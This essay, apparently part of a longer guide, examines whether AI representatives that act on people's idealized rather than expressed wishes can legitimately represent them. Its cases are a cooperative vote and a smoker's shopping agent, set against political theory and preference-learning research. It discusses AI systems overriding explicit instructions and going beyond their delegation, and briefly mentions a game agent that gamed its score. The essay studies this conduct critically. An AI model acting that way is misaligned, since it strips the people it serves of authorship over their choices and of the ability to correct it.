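# Can an AI that serves idealized rather than expressed wishes legitimately represent people?

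## Representation, and what it means to act on idealized wishes

An AI representative is an AI system that votes, speaks, negotiates or decides in a person's name. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, note that most research on such systems measures how closely they reproduce the preferences people express. A more ambitious proposal is for the system to act on what a person would prefer if they knew more, reasoned better or had longer to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a similar idea in 2004, which he called "extrapolated volition". *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI systems that vote small investors' shares, discusses the idea as a possible next step. The proposal raises the old question of whether a political representative who acts against your instructions, for reasons you would supposedly accept,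 still represents you.

Suppose Irene owns a flat in a housing cooperative whose members are about to vote on replacing the gas boilers with heat pumps. She lets an AI system cast her votes, and she tells it to vote no because she thinks the levy is too high. The system has her past votes, her messages to the committee and her household budget, and it predicts from them that she would vote yes if she spent an hour reading the engineer's report.

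Irene is the *represented person*, the person in whose name the system acts (law and economics call her the principal). Her instruction is an *expressed wish*, something a person has said, chosen or instructed. An *inferred wish* is what a system concludes a person now wants, based on their words, behaviour or profile. If the ballot also proposes a new bicycle shed, which Irene never mentioned, the system may infer from her record of opposing spending that she is against that too. The predicted yes on heat pumps is an *idealized wish*, what a person would want under improved conditions such as full information or calm reflection.

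Irene can check the inference about the bicycle shed in a few seconds by answering a question, but she could confirm the prediction about the heat pumps only after an hour's reading, which she has not done. Her agreement to a yes vote is *hypothetical consent*, meaning agreement a person would give under certain conditions but has not given. Predicting it is also a different task from predicting her present opinion. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) argues this with the case of a model that grew more hostile to the opposing party after balanced information, whereas people grew less hostile.

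If the system votes yes, it *overrides* her, meaning it acts against her expressed wish. Sending her the report with a note would be advice, and refusing to cast the vote would be declining to help. Neither is an override, though refusing could leave her without a vote if the deadline passes. Overriding Irene for her own good is *paternalism*, which philosophers call soft when the person's choice was uninformed or involuntary and hard when it was informed and voluntary.

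### Authorization and accountability

Most modern discussion of representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defines "to represent" as to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains this as making citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present where others make policy, and adds that the definition leaves too much open. Irene will not be at the meeting, for example, and the definition doesn't settle whether her instruction, her interests or her likely second thoughts should be present in her place, since all three are in some sense hers.

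Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, turned the idea into a test for software. A system represents a person well if its participation leads, in expectation, to results of equal value to those the person's own participation would have produced. They chose this test over requiring the system to reproduce the person's every utterance, which would be too strict, because many differences of wording change nothing, and also too lax, because small errors can compound over several rounds of discussion. By their standard the system should vote no, because Irene would have voted no had she filled in the ballot herself.

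Pitkin distinguished the quality of a representative's work from the representative's standing, which has two formal elements. *Authorization* is how someone gains the right to act in another's name, as a legislator does by winning an election. *Accountability* combines the representative's duty to explain their actions to the people they represent with those people's power to correct, sanction or dismiss them. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge has pointed out that writers often use "accountability" to mean only giving reasons or only facing the threat of punishment. A supreme court that publishes its opinions, for example, gives reasons without facing that threat.

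Neither element depends on how well a representative performs, so an incompetent legislator can hold a seat legitimately even though a more capable impostor could not. For Irene's system, authorization depends on whether the permission she gave it to cast her votes included permission to cast them against her instructions. The accuracy of its prediction does not affect this. Accountability depends on whether she would find out about the yes vote, get a reason for it, and be able to change it before the count. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform designed with accountability in mind, where AI agents join debates while their users are away, and the users can later edit or withdraw anything an agent has written for them.

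### Delegates and trustees

A *delegate* is a representative who follows the expressed wishes of the people they represent, while a *trustee* follows their own judgment of what is best for those people. Textbooks usually attribute the delegate view to James Madison and the trustee view to the British politician Edmund Burke, but the attribution to Madison is only partly correct.

In *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Madison defined a republic by "the delegation of the Government" to a few citizens elected by the rest. He valued this arrangement because the chosen body would "refine and enlarge the public views", and its voice might serve the public good better than the people's own. But he saw that men of "sinister designs" could also win the votes and then betray the voters.

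In August 1789, Madison rejected binding instructions when a member of the House of Representatives proposed that the Bill of Rights include the people's right to instruct their representatives. According to the *Debate in House of Representatives*, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, Madison agreed that people may tell their representatives what they want. But if the motion meant that representatives must obey, he said, "the declaration is not true". He asked whether a member must give up his own judgment when his voters instruct him to support a measure and he knows of circumstances, unknown to them, that convince him it will endanger the public. Irene's case is similar, but involves software rather than a congressman.

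The real defenders of the delegate view in that debate were John Page and Elbridge Gerry. Page thought instruction and representation "inseparably connected" in a republic. Gerry argued that the people remain sovereign after an election and therefore have a right "both to instruct and bind" those they elect. Roger Sherman answered that a member under instructions would need only to lay them on the table, which would make debate useless.

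Burke had made Sherman's point fifteen years earlier, in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. He had just been elected, and was replying to a fellow member who favoured binding instructions. He told the voters that their wishes should have "great weight" with him, and that he must always prefer their interest to his own. But he also owed them his judgment, and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. He argued that voters who issue instructions decide a question before anyone has discussed it, and may be three hundred miles from the debate. He also held that a member of Parliament serves the whole nation, and should resist a local interest that plainly harms the rest.

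These arguments apply only to some AI representatives. An agent that debates with other agents hears things its user has not, so Burke's complaint about distance applies to it. Irene's system fills in a ballot without taking part in any debate. If it has a reason to depart from her instruction, it could have sent her that reason to read.

Burke was also candid about whose judgment he was using. He granted that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will "ought to be superior" to his. He did not tell them that his votes were what they really wanted. And they could get rid of him: according to the editor's introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol* at the Library of Economics and Liberty, he went against his constituents on several issues, could not have won in 1780, and withdrew. (A patron then gave him a safe seat elsewhere.)

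### Where an idealizing system departs from both

A delegate would have voted no for Irene. A trustee in Burke's sense might have voted yes, but would then have told her that the judgment was the trustee's own and that she was free to find another trustee. The builder of an idealizing system claims instead that the yes vote is Irene's, and more truly hers than the no. The builder is claiming to be faithful to her wishes, as a delegate would, but the system also needs a trustee's freedom to depart from what she said.

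Combining the two roles weakens the checks that go with each. Irene can catch a disobedient delegate by comparing the vote with her instruction. With an idealizing system, a mismatch isn't evidence of a fault, because the system is meant to depart from her stated wishes whenever her idealized wishes differ. She can blame a trustee for a bad judgment because the trustee made it. The system's judgment is supposedly her own, and if she protests, the builder can reply that she is protesting without having read the report.

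Still, the claim to fidelity can be a good one. Suppose Irene has misread a yearly levy as a monthly one. A yes vote might then serve her own aim of keeping costs down better than her instruction does, and a friend who carried her proxy would feel foolish voting no. (The friend would probably ring her first.)

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues treat serving a person's idealized goals as the role of a trustee. That fits their experiment, in which one version of the trustee has a language model score how each vote would affect a voter over the next thirty years and then pick the higher total. But that score estimates a person's welfare, which can differ from what the person would want on reflection. Irene might read the whole report, accept that heat pumps would be better for her over thirty years, and still vote no because she would rather have the money now. If the system then votes yes, it is acting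 on its estimate of her good, and the vote no longer reflects her expressed or idealized wish.

The idea of an idealized wish is much older than AI. *The Federalist 63* (1788), usually attributed to Madison, describes moments when the people demand measures which they will later "be the most ready to lament and condemn". It contrasts these demands with "the cool and deliberate sense of the community", and its remedy is a senat​e that could delay the decision until passions had subsided. The delay lets people reconsider, and their reconsidered view then prevails. An idealizing system acts on an estimate of that view without waiting for people to form it. In Irene's cooperative, the nearest thing to Madison's senate would be a postponed ballot, with the engineer's report in her inbox.

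### Good results, perceived legitimacy and legitimacy

Even if the yes vote lowers the bills and pleases Irene, that good result doesn't show that the system had the right to cast it. *Legitimacy* is the right to act or decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's similar view of states, that a government is illegitimate if it imposes its order in an improper way, however just the order may be.

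*Perceived legitimacy*, people's belief that the right exists, is distinct from the right itself. The sociologist Max Weber, who wanted to explain why people obey, used "legitimacy" to mean only the belief. Surveys and experiments measure this belief, which can change even when the right does not. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 181 participants an interactive display of other people's views and recorded voices before announcing a decision on an issue such as the minimum wage. Those who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. However, the researchers had simulated every decision, made each one go against the participant, and chosen the displayed profiles so that the crowd seemed to back the result. This was a reasonable way to study whether losers accept a decision, but the extra trust cannot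 have been a response to anyone's right to decide, because nobody was making a real decision.

Public disbelief in an AI system's legitimacy does not settle whether the system is legitimate, any more than belief does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarizes a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate. That is a reason to expect resistance, and perhaps to doubt that many people would authorize such a system. It does not show whether a system that a particular person has authorized acts rightfully.

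The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential theory does tie legitimacy to results. He held that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first party's directives as binding than by judging for themselves. This test concerns authority over a person who receives directives and tries to follow them. Irene received none; the system acted in her name without involving her. Even if it understands her reasons better than she does, Raz's argument would at most make it a good guardian, and a guardian can serve someone well without representing them.

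### Systems that raise the question now

Ordinary assistants raise the question on a small scale. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes AI agents that work inside a user's accounts, comparing offers, filling in forms and drafting messages, with only the authority the user's permission gives them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) concludes from the law of agency that an agent wrongs the user when it goes beyond the scope of its delegation. If a user asks an assistant to renew a subscription and it cancels the subscription instead, on the ground that the user would regret the expense, defending the cancellation requires some argument that the delegation extended beyond what the user said.

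Voting proxies for small shareholders raise this question more sharply, since their proposers already aim for better-informed choices than the ones the investor states. So do *digital twins*, models built from one person's data to predict what that person would say or choose. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) suggests that a political twin could spare citizens the work of assessing many proposals by combining their earlier preferences with political information. If that information includes facts the citizen has never seen, the twin may be predicting the opinion of a better-informed person, whether or not its designers intended that. Some representatives of this general kind are already running. By May 2026 the Habermolt platform had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and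 colleagues had agents debate AI policy on behalf of 746 people.

Medical care may be the hardest setting. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues list healthcare among the fields where researchers now apply models that predict preferences. An unconscious patient has no present wish for the system to override, but also cannot correct the system.

Anyone who builds, authorizes or judges such a system first needs to know which wish it serves and how it computes that wish, because every later judgment depends on the answer. The next questions are whether the computed wish is still the person's own, and whether the system acts as a delegate, a trustee or something in between. After those come the questions of who authorized the system, for what, and when, if ever, it may override the person. Accuracy comes after authorization because even a perfect forecast of Irene's second thoughts would not settle who had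 allowed the system to act on them. The next question is how she can hold the system to account. The last is what changes when a system represents the whole cooperative, or a country, whose members would not all have the same second thoughts.

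## Establish which wish the system serves and how it is computed

Irene's system went directly from a stated no to a predicted yes. There are several wishes between those two that a system could serve, and a builder needs to know which one it is serving. Suppose Marek, a smoker, tells the AI agent that does his shopping, "Order me a carton of the cheapest cigarettes." The agent could serve any of seven wishes, each further from his words than the one before.

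| Wish served | What the agent orders | What the builder has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The literal instruction | The lowest-priced carton on sale anywhere, a menthol brand that takes five weeks to arrive | Nothing beyond the words |
| Its intended meaning | The cheapest ordinary carton that arrives this week | A grasp of language and custom |
| The wish inferred from behaviour | Two cartons of his usual, slightly dearer brand, like his last two orders | A record of choices, and a theory of how wants lead to choices |
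| The wish corrected for slips | One carton of the usual brand, because on those two orders he tapped the button twice | A rule for which choices were slips |
| The wish with full information | Nicotine patches, which he would want if he had read his scan results | A decision about which facts count, and a prediction of his response |
| The wish after reflection | Two packs, because after a quiet week of thought he would settle for smoking at weekends | A decision about how long he reflects, and in what mood |
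| The wish of a person who has grown | Nothing, because a Marek five years off cigarettes would hate the smell | A theory of what counts as growth |

The literal instruction and its intended meaning are both expressed wishes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) illustrates the gap between them with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and with an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a racing game by going round in circles without finishing the race. Working out what someone meant can be hard, but Marek remains the authority on the answer because he knows whether he meant to wait five weeks.

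The last three rows of the table are idealized wishes, and the last is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Gabriel points out that to serve such a wish, a builder has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the result no longer rests on observation alone. Like Irene with the heat pumps, Marek might not choose what is better for him even with full information, and Gabriel lists serving a person's interests as a separate goal.

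Correcting for slips is hard to classify. Marek would readily confirm that he tapped the button twice by mistake. But if the builder also counts as slips the cartons Marek buys after a bad day at work, and then all the cartons, the procedure has become idealization, even if it is still called error correction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes roughly the same distinction between ordinary inference from behaviour, which aims at revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases, which might count as trying to recover informed preferences.

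### From choices to wishes

The simplest way to use a record of choices is to imitate it. The builder trains a model to predict Marek's next order from his past ones, and the agent places the predicted order. Imitation needs no theory of what Marek wants, so it copies his mistakes, and it can add new ones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, recorded five people building houses in the video game Minecraft and trained imitators on the recordings. The best imitator predicted people's individual moves more accurately than any other model they tried, but after twenty minutes it had completed 71% of a house on average, compared with 95% for the people, apparently because small errors accumulated.

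To separate what people want from what they do, a builder needs an assumption about how wants produce choices. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that a person picks option a, U(a) is how much they value it, and β is how reliably they pick what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows, the probability that they pick a worse option approaches zero.

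Suppose Marek values his usual brand at 2 and the cheap brand at 1. If β is 1, the two options get weights of e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so he buys the usual brand 7.39/10.11 ≈ 73% of the time. If β is 3, he buys it 95% of the time.

A system that infers Marek's wishes runs this calculation backwards, starting from 73 purchases of the usual brand in 100 and searching for values that would make that record likely. A gap of 1 between the brands fits if β is 1. A gap of 2 fits equally well if β is 0.5, which describes a man who cares twice as much but chooses half as reliably. The record depends only on the product of the gap and β, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a reward function that is already known. β can also be negative, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) includes this case as the "anti-rational" person,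 who tends to pick the worse option. If β is −1 and Marek prefers the cheap brand by 1, he still buys the usual one 73% of the time.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is especially harmful. At β = 10, with the same gap of 1, the model predicts that Marek will buy the cheap brand about once in 22,000 orders, so it treats a single mis-tap as strong evidence that his tastes have changed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from case to case, with lower values where the feedback is probably unreliable. Applied to Marek, this would yield the wish corrected for slips, with orders from two in the morning counting for less, but someone would have to decide that those orders are less reliable than ones placed at Monday lunchtime.

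Noise can explain occasional slips, but not a habit that someone wishes they didn't have. In a choice between two options, any positive β implies that Marek values more whichever option he picks more often, so the model can't represent a man who smokes most days and would rather not. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* did find that a noisy-choice model with a learned β can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve inference. That helps when a bias makes someone's choices less consistent, but not when it makes them usually choose the option they value less.

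Much of the training of language models uses the same formula, in a two-option version called the Bradley–Terry model. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns values that make their choices likely. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that when people split evenly between two answers, the fitted values come out nearly equal, even if one answer is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. If Marek has bought patches and nicotine gum equally often, he may be indifferent, or he may never have read the leaflets. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value from attention and default habits. Where attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can put B above A even though A is better and the majority chose correctly in every comparison.

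### Assistance games

Unlike these methods, which only observe the person, an assistance game makes the person a participant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined it as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward, which only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities after every human action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reduces the design to three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

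In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot treats this as a sign that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. So people who know that a system is learning from them have a reason to act differently, and a system that doesn't allow for this will misread them.

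The misreading can be impossible to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape the human wants needs a block at the side next. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives the wanted shape a probability of 0.3 and assumes that the human acts as if alone, and so would start at the side half the time if building the other shape. A block at the side then raises the probability only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46, so the robot completes the wrong shape. It does the same if the human puts a block on top. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, no move by the human helps. The paper proposes a robot that treats each human move as a deliberate signal, which in this class of games frees the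 human from the robot's starting assumptions. Without such a remedy, the designer's initial guess about a person can outweigh anything the person does.

Early assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the method up to a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If their assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the others. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for the expert.

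The theory of assistance games assumes that the human knows the reward from the first move. Similarly, the players whom Laidlaw and colleagues recorded to model human behaviour could see a blueprint of the house on their screens. An assistance game could establish which brand Marek likes, but he may not yet know what he would want after reflection, and then he can't signal it to the system.

### Asking a language model

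A builder can skip the mathematics, tell a language model what is known about Marek, and ask what he would want if he had read his scan results. Fulay and colleagues, whose trustee relies on similar prompts, acknowledge that defining a person's best interest is "inherently normative".

Prompting is the easiest way to reach the lower rows of the table, because a language model will produce an answer for any condition the builder can describe. It is also the hardest method to inspect. A noisy-choice model requires someone to write down a value for β, whereas the wording of a prompt contains only some of the assumptions about what informed people want. The model absorbed the rest during training, and neither Marek nor the builder can read those.

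### The identification problem

Such assumptions are necessary however much data the system has. Suppose that a day's smoking gives Marek 5 units of enjoyment now and harms his health later. On one account, he cares about the harm as much as 8 units of enjoyment, but has a present bias that halves the weight he gives later things when he decides. On another, he cares about the harm only as much as 4 units and gives it full weight. On both accounts, smoking seems worth 5 − 4 = 1 to him when he decides, so with β = 1, both predict that he smokes on 73% of days.

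Without present bias, the Marek who weighs the harm at 8 units would rather not smoke, since 5 − 8 = −3. The Marek who weighs it at 4 units would keep smoking. A system that corrects for present bias should order patches for the first and cigarettes for the second, even though their daily records are identical.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes the pair fit, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Marek's smoking is therefore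 compatible with his loving cigarettes, hating them, or caring only about stamps.

Economists and computer scientists already knew that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that anyone can fit observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. Experiments that place people in new environments can sometimes resolve this kind of ambiguity. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is no further behaviour to learn from.

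The obvious reply is Occam's razor: pick the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find three absurd pairs among the shortest:

- a Marek who wants nothing, and whose planner just produces Marek's behaviour
- a Marek who always takes the most rewarding action, and whose only reward is for doing exactly what Marek does
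- a Marek who always takes the least rewarding action, and whose only aversion is to doing exactly what Marek does

A sensible pair should be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, and program length also depends on the programming language. However, they also show, without relying on the conjecture, that any sensible pair has a mirror image, with both the wants and the planner reversed, which is about as short in any reasonable language. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether Marek wants to smoke or wants not to.

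More data helps up to a point. If we ask Marek today whether he wants a carton of cigarettes delivered next week, both the enjoyment and the harm lie in the future, so he should decline if he has a present bias and accept if he doesn't. If he declines and then buys a carton when the day comes, the unbiased account becomes less plausible. But somebody still has to decide which choice was the mistake. The refusal may show what he wants, and the purchase may be weakness. Or the refusal may have been a pose, which is easy to strike when the cigarettes are a week away. If Marek adds that he wants to quit, that is more behaviour to interpret, since he may have said it to please his doctor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people discount the future unevenly, as present-biased people do, we cannot infer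 enough about their preferences from their behaviour to identify the best course of action.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a sharper result on the narrower problem of a user who learns from experience but misperceives it. Suppose patches relieve Marek's craving on half of all days, and he notices the relief only 60% of the time. In their model, he acts exactly like a man who always notices relief but whose patches work on only 30% of days. An observer who sees only actions can only guess which man he is, however long they watch.

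The researchers did find a way to detect confirmation bias. A user with this bias discounts disappointments, so if the system makes an option fail many times in a row, the biased user will stick with it after an unbiased user has dropped it. The test requires a system to disappoint its user on purpose. It would not work on Marek and his patches, because he registers failures just as the clear-sighted man does. It also requires the researchers to specify in advance which distortion to look for.

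Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She might want his money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Even if we could look inside her head, we could use the steps of her reasoning to distinguish the two explanations only if we already knew what each step stood for.

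There may also be no definite wish to find. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who is forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine, because she may choose differently the next time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so an AI system should treat preferences as evidence of these and not as its target. If so, a builder who wants to know what Marek really wants should ask about his reasons, which a purchase record does not contain.

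People regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Marek's sister, for example, has no doubt that he wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and they compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Every idealization contains at least one, such as the assumption that Marek's decision about next week outranks his decision about tonight. That assumption may be a good one, and his sister would certainly accept it, but a person had to add it because observation alone could not have supplied it.

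### Stated instructions against observed choices

Even if neither words nor choices reveal an idealized wish, a builder still needs to know which better predicts what a person will choose next. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received the participant's 13 choices. Another received only the written instructions. Both then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine the participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

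The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new decisions correctly, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent with no information about the participant 65%. The three-point difference between the first two is statistically solid but amounts to less than half a question in 13. More strikingly, just two past choices predicted as well as the written instructions if they came from the less obvious questions.

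The weakness was in what people wrote. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Observed choices were the better guide for 46% of participants, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor judges of which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not distinguishable from chance. The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

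The experiment measured success against participants' second-round choices throughout, so it tests how well wishes can be inferred and doesn't address idealized wishes. But it includes a case where an idealizing system would have to decide whether to follow people's choices or correct them. Suppose you prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are cut to a quarter of what they were, you must choose between a 25% chance of the smaller sum and a 20% chance of the larger. Many people then switch to the larger sum, which violates the standard theory of rational choice. Participants who showed such patterns more often were harder to predict, particularly from their instructions.

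A builder could treat the switch as a bias to remove or as a taste for certainty to respect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this kind of puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the instructions and the choices. When the two conflicted, agents running on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for agents running on GPT-5.4. A company that switches model suppliers may therefore change which wish its product serves without anyone deciding to.

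### What a designer must disclose

A designer should first state which wish in the table the system serves, and then the conditions of the idealization. "What you would want if fully informed" is too vague to check. Marek needs to know which facts the system assumes he has learned, how long it assumes he has thought about them, which of his choices it treats as mistakes, and how heavily it weighs his future against his present. If the system uses a prompt, the designer should publish its wording and the model's name. The designer should also say which prevails when Marek's instructions conflict with his record.

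The disclosure about data should cover where the record comes from, what period it spans, and what the system assumes about a person before it has any record. It should also say whether the system influenced the choices it learned from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the product. If Marek's agent has been recommending his usual brand for two years, the agent has partly caused his loyalty to it.

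Finally, the designer should name whoever set the conditions. The whole notice for Marek's agent could be short: "This agent orders what you would choose if you had read your medical results. It uses those results and two years of your purchases, but ignores anything you bought after midnight. Your health insurer set these conditions." Marek might accept everything in the notice except his insurer's role in setting the conditions.

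## Test whether the idealized wish is still the person's own

Suppose the insurer withdraws and Marek's own doctor sets the conditions. The agent still replaces the cigarettes he asked for with nicotine patches, on the ground that he would want them if he had read his scan results. The patches may well be good for him, but the agent represents him, rather than just looking after him, only if the wish for patches is his own.

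### The ideal advisor

Moral philosophers have most fully developed the idea that a better-informed version of you could speak for you. Peter Railton set out a well-known form of it in his 1986 essay *Moral Realism*, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He imagines an improved version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything relevant about A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and never chooses the wrong means to an end. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ had to step into A's place. Philosophers call A+ an ideal advisor.

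The view concerns what a person's idealized self would want for the actual person, not what it would want for itself, because the two need different things. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay by crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and wouldn't want to look.

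Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even knowing how little he would enjoy them.

Lonnie could also find this out by accident. He drinks the milk, feels worse, buys some 7-Up because the name is familiar, and wakes up feeling much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton thinks that experience often brings our wants closer to our interests, though he admits that people can go through life without noticing some of their most basic interests. He also predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than others do. So in his theory an ideal advisor has great authority, but someone who merely claims to know what that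 advisor would say has little.

The view attracts people who have to act for others and don't want to impose their own values. The advisor contributes facts and clear thinking, but applies them according to the person's own likes and dislikes. If Lonnie would rather be ill than drink water, Lonnie-Plus knows that too. Some corrections are also hard to object to. In Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot built by aliens and feels nothing. Someone acting for Alfred would hardly betray him by no longer trying to make it happy.

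However, a representative can't use Railton's formula unchanged, because it defines what is good for a person, which may differ from what that person would vote for. Even when fully informed, Irene might vote for a wheelchair ramp that she will help pay for and never use.

### One advisor, many possible lives

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. In crazy88 and the co-author's reconstruction, his argument begins with the claim that you can judge some lives only by living them. But living one life can leave you unable to experience another as you otherwise would have. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who has already had many kisses cannot find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who has had none.

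Perhaps the advisor could live each life, forget it, start the next one fresh, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life, alongside countless others, may be very different from living it, and that the procedure might drive the advisor insane. He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes with age, so there would be many advisors, who might disagree. For example, the advisor to Marek at thirty may see no harm in a cigarette that the advisor to Marek at sixty would forbid.

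Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains that choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one doesn't alter your tastes. It is harder to imagine choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, because you must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character on which to base a preference.

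Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the advisor knows everything. If the advisor knows only as much as the actual person could know, the difficulty may disappear. crazy88 and a co-author add a reply that is more useful to people building such systems. They argue that Railton was defining what is good for a person, and a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a system only needs a way of finding out what is good for a person that is accurate enough for its purpose.

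One possible method is a parliament of selves. A computer simulates many versions of the person, each developed along a different path, and these versions vote on what to do and trade favours. Nobody needs to live every life or lose their memory, and the vote settles disagreements. But somebody has to choose the members. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing at random could produce what the essay calls "a vote by the mad".

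Hardly any of this matters for the patches, because Marek knows what smoking is like, could try patches next week, and lacks only the contents of a scan report. It matters much more for the Marek who has been off cigarettes for five years. Suppose a builder simulates ten such Mareks, and six are glad they stopped while four say they lost their friends because of it. Majority rule would give the agent an answer, but Marek never agreed to let a majority of his possible selves decide for him. There is then no single idealized wish to serve, so the agent has no better guide than what Marek said.

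### An advisor with different feelings

Rosati also objects that, even if the advisor is possible, a person may have no interest in what her advisor wants. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her advisor must be able to feel for them, and so may want her to be gentler. But the woman lacks that empathy, so she may have no interest in being gentler. As Norlin puts the point, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

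In a grimmer version from Sobel's 1994 article, an advisor accustomed to perfect knowledge might regard the actual person as we would regard ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. The parliament of selves has no obvious defence against this, since its members might all share the advisor's prejudice.

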